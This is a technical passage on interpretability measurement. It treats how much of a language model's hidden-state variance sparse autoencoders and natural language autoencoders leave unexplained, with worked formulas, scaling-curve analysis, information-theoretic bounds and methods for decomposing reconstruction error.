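Suppose the FVU is 0.30 with one description and 0.24 when we average the reconstructions from four. The difference of 0.06 is three quarters of V, so sampling noise (V) accounts for 0.08 of the original 0.30. The other 0.22 (B) would remain however many descriptions we averaged.

Two checks can show whether the split is right. The average of two reconstructions should have an FVU of 0.26, and two reconstructions of the same state should differ by a mean squared distance of 2V, or 0.16 times the variance. The formula assumes a plain average. An average of several unit vectors has a length below one, and if the researcher rescales it to unit length, the formula is only approximate.

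An auditor who reads a single description, of up to 500 tokens, should use 0.30, and one who reads all four, up to 2,000 tokens in total, should use 0.24. The corrected 0.22 is more useful for studying what the verbalizer tends to leave out, but it still includes any mistake the reconstructor makes consistently, even when the text contains the right information.

The choice of test texts adds another kind of noise. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used ten neutral prompts and ten related to each finetuned model's training, and took states from four positions in each prompt. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, which is better than resampling single states because states from the same prompt share much of their context and so aren't independent. On the prompts related to the secret words, FVE fell by an average of 0.02 for one Gemma model and 0.05 for the other, and the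 fall wasn't statistically significant for any single finetuned version.

### Comparing with more than the mean

Beating the mean is a weak test of a decoder. A hidden state depends on the text before it, often heavily on the last few tokens, so a decoder can score well by passing on text that the auditor already has.

To see how much of the score this could explain, a researcher can train a reconstructor on a short piece of the prompt instead of on a description. Suppose a reconstructor that sees only the last 12 tokens reaches an FVE of 0.64, and an NLA for the same states reaches 0.80. The 12 tokens leave 0.36 of the variance unexplained and the NLA leaves 0.20. Relative to this stronger baseline, the NLA's improvement is

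(0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44

Someone could get most of the NLA's score from a dozen words of the prompt, and the NLA closes a little under half of the remaining gap.

The tokens and the description may each convey things that the other misses, so the difference of 0.16 isn't exactly what the description adds. A third reconstructor that is given both the 12 tokens and the description would show how much each adds to the other. If it reached 0.94, the description would add 0.30 to what the tokens provide, and the tokens would add 0.14 to what the description provides. The researcher has to train each reconstructor on its own kind of input. An NLA's reconstructor was trained on descriptions, so it would probably do badly on a raw fragment of the prompt and make the baseline look too weak.

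This comparison is worth running on NLAs because the verbalizer starts out tending to describe recent tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write the warm-start descriptions and required each one to finish by describing the very end of the text. If describing recent tokens helps the reconstructor, training will reinforce that tendency.

The warm start also provides a baseline. It typically brings an NLA to an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning. Later gains in FVE come from training on reconstruction, and they don't always make the descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs on Qwen3-8B, all the auditing scores they tracked rose over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing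 suggest that the descriptions replace information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more.

### Reported figures

The table gives the fractions researchers have reported and the choices behind them. "Centred" means the denominator is the variance around the mean.

| Decoder and source | Model and layer | Denominator | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA after the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Typical value across their models | Centred, unit-length states | Under 500 tokens of text | 0.3–0.4 |
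| NLA after full training, same source | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two thirds of the way through | Centred, unit-length states | Under 500 tokens of text | 0.6–0.8 |
| NLA before and after reinforcement learning, same source | Gemma-3-27B, layer 41 | Centred, unit-length states | Under 500 tokens of text | 0.38, then 0.71 |
| NLA, Denamganaï | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 21, near the end of chats | None, angle only | One description | Squared error of 0.146 |
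| SAEs, Cagnetta and Acevedo | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, Pythia-160M, all layers tested | Average squared length, longest states excluded | Set by each SAE | Above 0.7 |

The two Gemma figures are the easiest to compare, because they come from the same NLA before and after training. The leftover fell from 0.62 to 0.29 of the variance after a day and a half of training on 16 H100 graphics processors, although Gemma itself did not change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps adds about the same amount each time. The measured leftover therefore depends partly on how long the NLA is trained.

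The three Claude models are hard to compare because each NLA had a different amount of training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the results as separate demonstrations. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout than those for the two Haiku models, yet it did best on four of their five tests of whether descriptions convey known facts. We therefore can't conclude from its lower FVE that Opus's hidden states contain more that is hard to describe.

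The SAE and NLA scores are both around 0.7, but they are calculated differently. The SAE calculation doesn't subtract the mean, counts length and leaves out the longest states, while the NLA calculation subtracts the mean, ignores length and includes the longest states. If the mean accounted for half the squared length in some layer, an SAE score of 0.7 there would correspond to an FVE of 0.4. He et al. used a predict-the-mean baseline for their Qwen3 SAEs, so their scores are more comparable to the NLA scores, though they measured them on a different model and on educational web text.

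Denamganaï's result can't be converted to the same scale without the variance of the states he tested. Treating the missing mean as zero would give an FVE of 0.85, higher than any other NLA in the table, but the true FVE is probably no higher than about 0.7.

The budgets have no common unit either. An SAE with 80 active features from a dictionary of 65,000 needs about 16 bits to identify each feature, plus a number for its strength. An NLA may use hundreds of words but can't attach an exact strength to any of them. Increasing a budget doesn't always raise the FVE by much. When He and colleagues doubled the target number of active features from 80 to 160, the FVE barely changed, although replacing the original state with the reconstruction generally harmed the model's predictions less.

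## Bounding how much could be unreadable

The fully trained NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Gemma-3-27B left 29% of the variance at layer 41 unexplained. That figure is an upper limit on the unreadable share U, the lowest FVU that any decoder of the same kind and budget could reach:

0 ≤ U ≤ 0.29

A better decoder would lower the upper limit. Only a proof about every decoder of the kind could raise the lower one above zero.

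### Making the upper limit hold

The limit holds only if the researcher measures the FVU on states outside the decoder's training data, which the decoder may have memorised.

Held-out scores also contain sampling error. If a researcher measures an FVU of 0.30 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.32, the cautious upper limit is 0.32. Picking the best-scoring of many decoders biases the measured FVU downward. Suppose 20 decoders all have a true FVU of 0.30, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest score will be about 0.28 on average. Scoring the chosen decoder again on fresh states removes this bias.

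### Combining decoders

A cheap way to lower the limit is to average the reconstructions of two decoders. If they leave e₁ and e₂ for the same state, the average leaves (e₁ + e₂)/2. Taking the mean squared length gives

FVU of the average = (F₁ + F₂ + 2C) / 4

where F₁ and F₂ are the two FVUs, and C is the mean inner product of e₁ and e₂ divided by the variance of the states. If both FVUs equal F, the correlation between the errors is ρ = C/F, and the formula becomes

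FVU of the average = F · (1 + ρ) / 2

Two decoders that each leave 30% unexplained therefore leave 15% when averaged, provided their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average leaves 27%. Adding more decoders at that correlation doesn't help much, since averaging ten leaves 24.6% and no number gets below 24%.

The correlation is easy to find, because r₁ − r₂ = e₂ − e₁. The mean squared distance between the two reconstructions, divided by the variance, is F₁ + F₂ − 2C, so

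FVU of the average = (F₁ + F₂)/2 − disagreement/4

If two decoders each leave 0.30 of the variance unexplained, and the mean squared difference between their reconstructions is 0.12 of the variance, averaging the reconstructions leaves 0.27 unexplained. The same calculation applies to two descriptions sampled from one verbalizer. In the earlier example, a single description had an FVU of 0.30, and 0.22 remained however many descriptions we averaged, so the correlation between the reconstruction errors of two descriptions is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73.

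Averaging two reconstructions can also be worse than using the better decoder alone. If the decoders have FVUs of 0.30 and 0.50 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an FVU of about 0.35. Averaging also works poorly when the decoders recover different parts of the state, because it halves whatever only one of them recovered. For example, if the earlier SAE recovers 50% of the variance and the NLA recovers a different 20%, their average leaves 47.5% unexplained. Adding the two reconstructions, after subtracting the mean state from each, leaves 30%.

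A safer method is to choose the weights by regression. The researcher fits the regression to predict h from r₁ and r₂ on one set of states, then measures the FVU on another. The regression must not take h itself as an input, because it could then copy what the decoders missed.

We only partly know how strongly the errors of real decoders correlate. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) compared SAEs of different widths for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active features. Multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's squared error well, though less well when their sizes were very different. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

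This suggests that averaging them would gain little, but doesn't prove it, because the comparison covers only the lengths of the errors. If two errors of length one on the same token are perpendicular, their average has half the squared length. A researcher needs to measure the difference between the reconstructions to know whether averaging would help.

A combination also uses a larger budget. The average of two SAEs with 80 active features each is an SAE with a dictionary twice as large and up to 160 active features. The average of two NLA reconstructions depends on two descriptions, which may total 1,000 tokens. The combination's lower figure is an upper limit for the larger budget and doesn't change the limit for the original one.

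### What a lower bound requires

The required proof exists for some simple kinds of decoder. One kind has reconstructions that all lie in a single fixed, flat 100-dimensional space, which the researcher may choose freely. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice is the space spanned by the first 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most. If those components hold 90% of the variance, every decoder of this kind leaves at least 10% unexplained, however it picks a point in the space.

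The proof doesn't cover SAEs or NLAs. An SAE with 100 active features can use a different 100 directions for each state, so its reconstructions can spread over the whole residual stream. Extrapolating from SAEs of increasing size, or counting how much information a short text can hold, might seem to give a lower bound for these decoders.

### The constant in the SAE scaling curve

Larger SAEs leave less unexplained, but with diminishing returns. Researchers often describe the trend with a curve of the form

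FVU(n) = c + a · n^(−b)

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the FVU approaches c. It is tempting to read c as the part that no SAE can recover.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted this curve to SAEs for GPT-4. They used TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features at k by keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero. They took the states from five sixths of the way through the model, on texts of 64 tokens, and scaled them to length one. To get an FVU, they divided the error by the error from always predicting the mean. They hadn't expected the curve to need a constant, but including one substantially improved the fit.

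Their formula gives a c of about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. For k = 32, the whole curve is

FVU ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 · n^(−0.163)

This fit gives an FVU of 0.42 for 131,000 features and 0.30 for 16.8 million. An FVU of 0.21 would require more than 20 trillion features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features, but they lacked the computing power to train it to convergence and left it out of the fit. The 0.20 is therefore an extrapolation to dictionaries far larger than any they measured.

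Such a formula is useful within the measured range. For example, it predicts that doubling n from 131,000 and k from 32 lowers the FVU from 0.42 to 0.35. Averaging two SAEs of the original size uses the same total n and k, but it does better than the single larger SAE only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.68.

Two later studies estimated the constant for other models. Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the Gemma SAEs described above while decomposing SAE error, and stated that their extrapolation assumes the observed trends continue. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) examined 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had only two dictionary widths across the range, too few to estimate a constant, so they fitted one at only three layers of each model.

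Within each model, the constant was higher in layers where the states lie on a more curved surface and vary locally in more directions. Their constants are hard to compare with Gao's because they divided each error by the squared length of the state instead of the variance, and left out the tokens with the highest and lowest errors.

### Why the constant isn't a lower bound

A small error in one measurement can change c greatly. Suppose SAEs with 16,000, 128,000 and 1 million features have FVUs of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.30. Each step multiplies the width by about eight. The first step lowers the FVU by 0.06 and the second by 0.04, two thirds as much. If the improvements keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones add up to 0.08, and c = 0.22. If the widest SAE instead has an FVU of 0.29, the second improvement is five sixths of the first, the remaining ones add up to 0.25, and c = 0.04.

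The widest SAEs are also the most likely to have too high an error. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the Gemma SAEs with 1 million features received about a quarter of the training they needed to converge, assuming the training needed grows with width as it did for Gao's SAEs. Insufficient training raises the last point on the curve, which raises the fitted constant.

The fitted values of the constant and the exponent b also depend on each other. At the three fitted layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 50 active features, b was between 0.38 and 0.40 when the curve included a constant. Without one, b ranged from 0.23 at the least curved layer to 0.12 at the most curved. Gao's fit, which includes a constant, gives a b of 0.18 for the same number of active features. Because these estimates differ so much, the curve's behaviour at enormous widths remains very uncertain.

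A curve without a constant may fit the same data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a pure power law fitted its results with an R² above 0.93 and exponents from 0.12 to 0.18, for SAEs trained on text embeddings. These embeddings summarise whole texts and aren't hidden states of the kind discussed here, so this doesn't contradict Gao's fit.

Zaher and colleagues compared a formula that includes the constant with alternatives such as a sum of two power laws, in which both terms shrink to zero. The formula with the constant scored best at five of the six layers on a measure that balances fit against complexity. That favours it for the widths they tested, but a second power law that shrinks slowly enough would look like a constant over any range that people can test.

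Gao and colleagues explain the constant with a term of this sort. They suggest that part of the state may be unstructured noise, for which the exponent would be close to zero. Zaher and colleagues report that Gao's SAEs trained on pure Gaussian noise had an exponent of 0.04. With that exponent, a thousandfold increase in width removes only a quarter of the error, but a large enough increase would remove nearly all of it.

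The exponent could also change outside the measured range. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models features that form curved families, or manifolds, instead of single directions. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a common manifold with more and more directions, and it may do this instead of discovering rarer features. The slope at current sizes then reflects how fast this covering improves the fit, so it is a poor guide to when the SAE would learn the rarer features.

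Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that some error would remain even with an infinitely large dictionary, because the possible sums of a fixed set of k directions form a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from it. They tested the role of curvature on 150 artificial surfaces. SAEs reconstructed the flat ones almost perfectly. For the curved ones, the error at the largest width trained depended mainly on curvature.

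The experiment shows that curvature makes reconstruction harder at a given width, but the argument about infinite dictionaries fails for the best possible dictionary. For example, if the states are points on a circle of radius one and the SAE uses one direction at a time, 8 evenly spaced directions leave 5% of the variance unexplained, 16 leave 1.3%, and 100 leave 0.03%. The circle is curved and satisfies the appendix's condition on k, yet the unexplained share goes to zero as directions are added, because each direction covers a shorter arc.

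Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature can reconstruct everything if its directions fill the space densely, though such a dictionary would be "completely structureless and uninteresting". U is therefore zero at any k for SAEs of unlimited width, whatever constant the curve suggests. The main text of *The Geometric Wall* leaves open whether the constant persists at infinite width, though its appendix is less cautious.

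One could instead limit the width and look for the lowest FVU of any SAE with, say, 32 active features and 16 million in total. That number may well be above zero. The curve still doesn't bound it from below, because each point comes from an SAE that someone trained and that may not be the best of its size. Gao and colleagues showed this by taking trained SAEs, keeping the same features active for each state, and adjusting only the features' strengths. The error fell noticeably, even for TopK SAEs. Choosing better features as well could lower it further.

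### How much a short text can hold

A description of limited length can convey only so much information, so we may be able to prove that it must leave out some of the state. The rate-distortion bound from information theory is a result of this form, and it applies to every possible pair of verbalizer and reconstructor.

Start with a single number h that follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². A text conveys R bits about h, and a reconstructor turns the text into an estimate r with mean squared error D. The reconstructor can't add information about h, so r conveys at most R bits too. Write H for differential entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a continuous quantity is. Then

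R ≥ H(h) − H(h | r)

= H(h) − H(h − r | r)

≥ H(h) − H(h − r)

≥ ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeD)

= ½ log₂(σ²/D)

The second line holds because subtracting a known number doesn't change how uncertain h is. The third holds because ignoring r can only increase the uncertainty about the error. The fourth uses the fact that, among all distributions with the same mean square, the Gaussian with mean zero has the highest entropy. Rearranging gives

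D ≥ σ² · 2^(−2R)

Each extra bit can cut the mean squared error to a quarter at best. For d independent coordinates with equal variance, the best plan is to split the bits evenly, so

FVU ≥ 2^(−2R/d)

With 1,000 bits and 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate gets about a quarter of a bit, so the FVU is at least 2^(−0.488), or 0.71, and the FVE can't exceed 0.29.

A text that carries at most 17 bits per token needs at least 59 tokens to convey 1,000 bits. Readable English carries much less per token, because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. If we assume 4 bits per token, 1,000 bits take 250 tokens. Any randomness in how the verbalizer words its description uses up some of those bits without conveying anything about h.

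Hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which changes the result a lot. Suppose 100 dimensions hold 90% of the variance and the other 3,996 share the remaining 10%. If all 1,000 bits go to the 100 large dimensions, each gets 10 bits, which leaves an error of about a millionth of its variance, and the FVE is 0.90.

This is slightly wasteful, because after four or five bits, the error in a large dimension is about as small as the variance of a small one. It is best to assign bits to whichever dimensions currently have the largest error. Here that means about 440 bits for the large dimensions and 560 for the small ones, which raises the FVE to 0.92.

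| Bits in the text | Highest FVE, 4,096 equal dimensions | Highest FVE, 90% of variance in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

These ceilings apply only if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. Putting the measured covariance of real hidden states into the formula wouldn't give a ceiling for them, because for a given covariance and error, no distribution needs more bits to describe than a Gaussian, and others may need far fewer.

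An extreme example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each state has 4,096 coordinates, of which exactly one is nonzero and equals 64 or −64, and all 8,192 possible states are equally likely. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, as in the equal Gaussian case. Thirteen bits of text are enough to identify the state exactly, so the FVE is 1. For the Gaussian with the same covariance, 13 bits give an FVE of at most 0.004.

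For real hidden states, quoting the input can similarly get around the Gaussian ceiling, with an FVE of up to 1. At 4 bits per token, a 100-token prompt contains about 400 bits. With 400 bits and 4,096 equal dimensions, the Gaussian formula would give a ceiling of 0.13.

The Gaussian calculation gives another upper limit on the leftover when the encoding is unrestricted. For real states with a measured covariance, it shows roughly how well some code of that length could describe them, at least when the code may describe many states together. That code needn't be readable by a person, so the calculation doesn't give an upper limit for readable descriptions.

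A researcher can create a case with a real lower bound by adding noise. Suppose she adds independent Gaussian noise to every state, spread equally over 4,096 dimensions and making up 10% of the noisy states' variance. She then uses decoders to reconstruct the noisy states from texts of at most 58 tokens, which can't carry more than 1,000 bits. Even a decoder that already had the original state would have to get the noise from the text, and 1,000 bits would leave at least 71% of the noise's variance unexplained. Every such decoder therefore has an FVU of at least 0.071, whatever the distribution of the original states.

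This bound holds because she knows how the noise arises. She could use it to check extrapolations. If she fits a scaling curve to the scores of text decoders on the noisy states and gets a constant below 0.071, the fit is wrong.

### What failed decoders allow us to conclude

Suppose a team trains five NLAs from different starting points. On held-out chats, each leaves between 30% and 34% of the variance at layer 24 unexplained, and the best combination of two leaves 27%. On chats like these, two descriptions of up to 500 tokens each can therefore convey at least 73% of the variance, so at most 27% is unreadable with descriptions of that kind and length, give or take sampling error.

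They can't conclude that 27% is unreadable, or that 10% is, and a hundred more failures wouldn't change this.

Repeated failures give some reason to expect that another NLA trained the same way will also leave about 30% unexplained, but they are much weaker evidence about NLAs trained differently. If several teams had trained NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and all stopped after the warm start, they might have agreed closely on an FVU of about 0.62. Yet reinforcement learning lowered the FVU to 0.29 with the same kind of decoder and the same limit on the text.

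## Finding out what the leftover contains

The leftover contains both structure in the model's hidden state that the decoder missed and error that the decoder introduced, for example by assigning a feature the wrong strength. A better decoder could recover the missed structure, while the introduced error depends mostly on which decoder is used.

To separate the two for SAEs, Engels and colleagues describe the hidden state as a sum of features plus a dense term:

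h = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_n y_n + dense

Each y is a feature's direction, and each w is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. The dense term covers anything that isn't a sparse sum of directions, whether noise or real structure. Suppose an SAE has learned only the m most common features, with approximate strengths ŵ and directions ŷ. Its leftover is then

e = (w_{m+1}y_{m+1} + … + w_n y_n) + dense + Σ_{i≤m} (w_i y_i − ŵ_i ŷ_i)

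The SAE missed the features in the first bracket and the dense term. It created the final sum.

Linear regression can partly separate missing features from error the SAE creates. If a missing feature is orthogonal to everything else in the state, a fixed projection of h isolates it, so a linear map from h to e can predict it exactly. Created error depends on which features cross the SAE's thresholds, and a linear map approximates a threshold poorly. The map must be linear because the SAE computes r from h, so e is also a function of h, and an unrestricted predictor would predict all of e exactly.

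### Linear and nonlinear error in SAEs

Engels and colleagues ran this regression on 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 hidden states. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest.

They first predicted only the size of the error, by fitting ‖e‖² ≈ a·h plus a constant. The fit explained 70 to 95% of the variance in most settings, but less in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the length of h, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

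A linear function could predict the squared length of e if e contains missing features. Suppose e contains two perpendicular features that are either absent or present at strengths 2 and 3. With both present, e = (2, 3) and its squared length is 13. A probe with weights (2, 3) gives 2×2 + 3×3 = 13. With only the first present, the squared length and the probe's output are both 4. The match is exact for features that switch on and off at a fixed strength, and approximate for others.

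Predicting the error vector e itself, as Bh plus a constant, was harder. The fit explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates, and less for SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active features. Engels and colleagues call Bh the linear error and the rest, e − Bh, the nonlinear error.

They then compared SAEs of different widths with the same number of active features. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear error made up nearly the same share of the state's variance at every width. In an invented example, a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the regression predicts half of its error, which leaves 0.15 as nonlinear. A wider SAE has an FVU of 0.24 and the regression predicts 37.5% of its error, which also leaves 0.15. The improvement comes entirely from the linear error, which falls from 0.15 to 0.09. In a sample of individual tokens, the linear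 error also shrank with width while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. At four other layers, the nonlinear share fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although fewer SAEs were available there.

A wider dictionary contains more features, so the part of the error that shrinks with width plausibly consists of features that narrower SAEs lacked. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense term, and that the SAE creates most of the nonlinear error.

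To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one SAE, which had 16,000 features and about 60 active at a time. The two parts were about equally large. The new SAE left 54% of the variance of the linear error unexplained and 59% for the nonlinear error. A language model then wrote an explanation of each new feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for features from the linear error. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from h than the size of the linear error, as one would expect if it contained fewer missing features. (Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size when left out, so "created by the SAE" doesn't mean "harmless to omit".)

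These results are in the expected direction, but the gaps between the new SAEs are small and come from a single original SAE. The new SAE also recovered 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that part has considerable structure. This doesn't prove that the original SAE missed real features there, because created error also has structure. If an SAE often gets the strength of its "Spanish" feature wrong, the error points along the "Spanish" direction, and a second SAE can learn that direction.

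Nobody knows the true features of a real hidden state, so Engels and colleagues checked the split on artificial ones. For these they used an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, and passed them back through the SAE. They deleted dictionary entries to imitate missing features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense term, and added noise to the output to imitate created error. The regression's estimate of the dense term correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and its estimate of created error correlated with the output noise at 0.90. Each estimate responded only slightly to the other kind of noise.

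However, the method failed on artificial states built from random directions. Even without noise, removing features changed the apparent nonlinear error, which should have stayed constant. The method therefore depends on how the features are arranged, and most of what we know about the arrangement of real features comes from SAEs.

The regression can sort error wrongly in both directions. Suppose a feature's strength x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and an SAE reports it exactly when it is above 0.5 and reports zero otherwise. The error is then x below the threshold and zero above it, and the SAE created all of it. Yet a straight line fitted to x explains 20% of the error's variance, so the regression would count that share as linear. Conversely, a linear projection can't cleanly isolate a missing feature whose direction overlaps with those of other features, so the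 regression would count some of that feature as nonlinear.

In another experiment, Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for a better set of active features for each state. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear share hardly changed. So if the SAE does create the nonlinear error, a poor choice of features is probably not the main cause. The dictionary's directions may be slightly wrong, or 60 directions may be too few to approximate the state closely.

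The SAE's own reconstruction also predicted half of the variance of the nonlinear error. That sounds like a discovery, but Engels and colleagues warn that it is partly built in. Since e = h − r, we have

r = (h − Bh) − nonlinear error

The reconstruction contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed, so some correlation between them is unavoidable. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model, which don't have this problem, predicted only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error.

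### Features that are active on most tokens

The regression can't show whether the dense term is noise. Gao and colleagues suggested that unstructured noise might explain the constant in their scaling curve, but an SAE has a reason to leave out dense structure even if it isn't noise. The SAE allows only 60 active features per token, so a feature that is active on half of all tokens takes up one of those places half the time.

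The dictionary does contain some dense features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied those active on more than 10% of tokens. Such features are hard to name from the texts that activate them, and researchers had suspected they were a by-product of SAE training.

To test whether dense features are a by-product of training, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense features span. They set that part of every hidden state to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned virtually no dense features, though they should have reappeared if they were a by-product of training. As a control, the researchers removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, and dense features appeared as before. The result held for two dictionary sizes, and longer training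 didn't reduce the number of dense features either. Dense features therefore come from something in the hidden states.

Many of these features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE can't give a feature a negative strength, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that goes both up and down.

Sun and colleagues worked out what several groups of them do. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, which a model needs at every token. Others, late in the model, raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. Another group lies in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, so they would look useless to anyone reading their top tokens. Removing some of these directions changed how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, but the change was much smaller when the researchers froze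 the scaling in the final normalisation. The model therefore seems to use the length of these components to adjust its confidence without favouring any particular word.

One group of features has no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of these features appeared to track "casino facts" against "looking for a buyer", and in another text the same pair tracked "healthcare" against "press conference". When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions, its continuation often moved towards whichever topic the feature had tracked in that text. For the pairs that steered best, a judge found 2 to 5% of the continuations unclear when shown examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% unclear when shown examples from other texts. The features may record which topic is active. Even if an SAE reconstructs such a component perfectly, no single label for it is right, so a reader may still not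 learn what it means.

This evidence weakens the argument that a component must be noise because it is active on most tokens. But it is about dense structure that SAEs recovered, so it doesn't show that the dense part of a leftover is meaningful.

### Testing the leftover for a known feature

To look for a particular feature, a researcher can train a probe on e instead of h. If the probe detects the feature in new texts, that does not necessarily mean the decoder missed it.

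That conclusion can be completely wrong. Suppose a direction in h carries the value s, which is 1 when the text is in Spanish and −1 when it isn't. The decoder returns 0.8s, so the leftover contains 0.2s. A probe on the leftover can multiply by five to recover s and classify every text correctly, but a probe on the reconstruction could do the same. If a decoder shrinks every state towards the mean by 10%, the FVU is only 0.01, yet a linear probe can find everything in the leftover that it could find in h.

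Engels and colleagues had to consider shrinkage in their own regression, because the Gemma SAE reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original states. If shrinkage alone had caused the linear error, the error would have pointed along h, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

Reconstructions can be too short without shrinkage. If an SAE omitted only a perpendicular component with 19% of the state's squared length, its reconstructions would be 10% too short, and the omitted component would have a cosine of √0.19 ≈ 0.44 with the state, close to the observed value. But these figures describe whole vectors, so an SAE could still be shrinking the one feature that a researcher is probing for.

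The remedy is to ask how much the leftover improves a prediction that already uses the reconstruction. The usable information of Xu and colleagues extends naturally to this question:

I_V(e → Y | r) = H_V(Y | r) − H_V(Y | r, e)

Here Y is the feature, and H_V is again the lowest average surprise that predictors in the family V can reach. The first term uses r alone, and the second uses both r and e. If V includes predictors that don't use e, the difference can't be negative, though an estimate of it from limited data can be.

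The table compares four decoders that handle s differently. A decoder may add noise n or report an unrelated value u. The variables s, n and u are independent, with mean zero and variances 1, 0.36 and 1 respectively. Each percentage is the share of the variance of s that the best linear predictor explains.

| What the decoder did | r | e | From r | From e | From both | Added by e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
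| Shrank the feature | 0.8s | 0.2s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shrank it and added noise | 0.8s + n | 0.2s − n | 64% | 10% | 100% | 36% |
| Omitted it | 0 | s | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reported an unrelated value | u | s − u | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A probe on the leftover alone gives the right answer only when the decoder omitted the feature entirely. It wrongly indicates a loss for the shrunken feature and underestimates the loss in the two cases where the decoder added something. In those two cases, the leftover helps because the predictor can use it to cancel the decoder's errors. The information the leftover adds therefore includes both structure the decoder missed and corrections for errors the decoder introduced.

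For a yes-or-no feature, the same comparison can be made in bits. Suppose half the texts have the feature, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A predictor that uses r and is always 90% confident, and right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If using e as well makes it right 95% of the time, with matching confidence, 0.29 bits remain, so the leftover adds 0.18 bits. A probe on e alone that is right 80% of the time, with matching confidence, would give an estimate of 0.28 bits, which overstates what e adds to r.

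For a fair comparison, both predictors need the same form and training texts, and r and e need a common scale. Training often penalises large weights, which would make a small leftover that needs them seem less useful than it is. Extra inputs also make overfitting easier, so a good control replaces each e with the leftover from a randomly chosen other text. If the predictor still improves, the gain doesn't come from the leftover's content.

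The starting point should also be limited to what a person reading the decoder's output sees. For an SAE, that means only the active features with usable names. For an NLA, it means the description, because the reconstruction may contain information that the words don't convey.

### Where a natural language autoencoder loses information

An NLA can lose a component at two points. The verbalizer may leave it out of the description, or the reconstructor may fail to rebuild it from a description that does mention it. These failures look identical in the leftover, but only the first causes a person reading the description to miss the component.

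In principle, the squared error divides exactly between them. Let z be the description, and let m(z) be the average of all the hidden states that lead the verbalizer to write z. Then

E‖h − r‖² = E‖h − m(z)‖² + E‖m(z) − r‖²

No reconstructor can do better than m(z), so the first term is the error that remains even with the best possible reconstruction from the text. The second is the additional error from using a reconstructor that differs from m(z). The terms add because h − m(z) averages to zero for each description.

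Nobody can compute m(z) directly because a description of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice. A researcher can instead keep the descriptions fixed and train a stronger reconstructor on them. If the FVU on new states falls from 0.30 to 0.25, at least 0.05 of the original FVU was due to the reconstructor, and at most 0.25 is due to information missing from the descriptions.

To find where a particular component is lost, a researcher can remove it from the verbalizer's input. If she has found the direction that indicates Spanish text, for example, she replaces the state's value along that direction with its average and has the verbalizer write 20 descriptions of the original state and 20 of the altered one. A judge who doesn't know which set is which counts how many descriptions in each identify the text as Spanish. Comparing two sets from the same state shows how much the count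 varies by chance.

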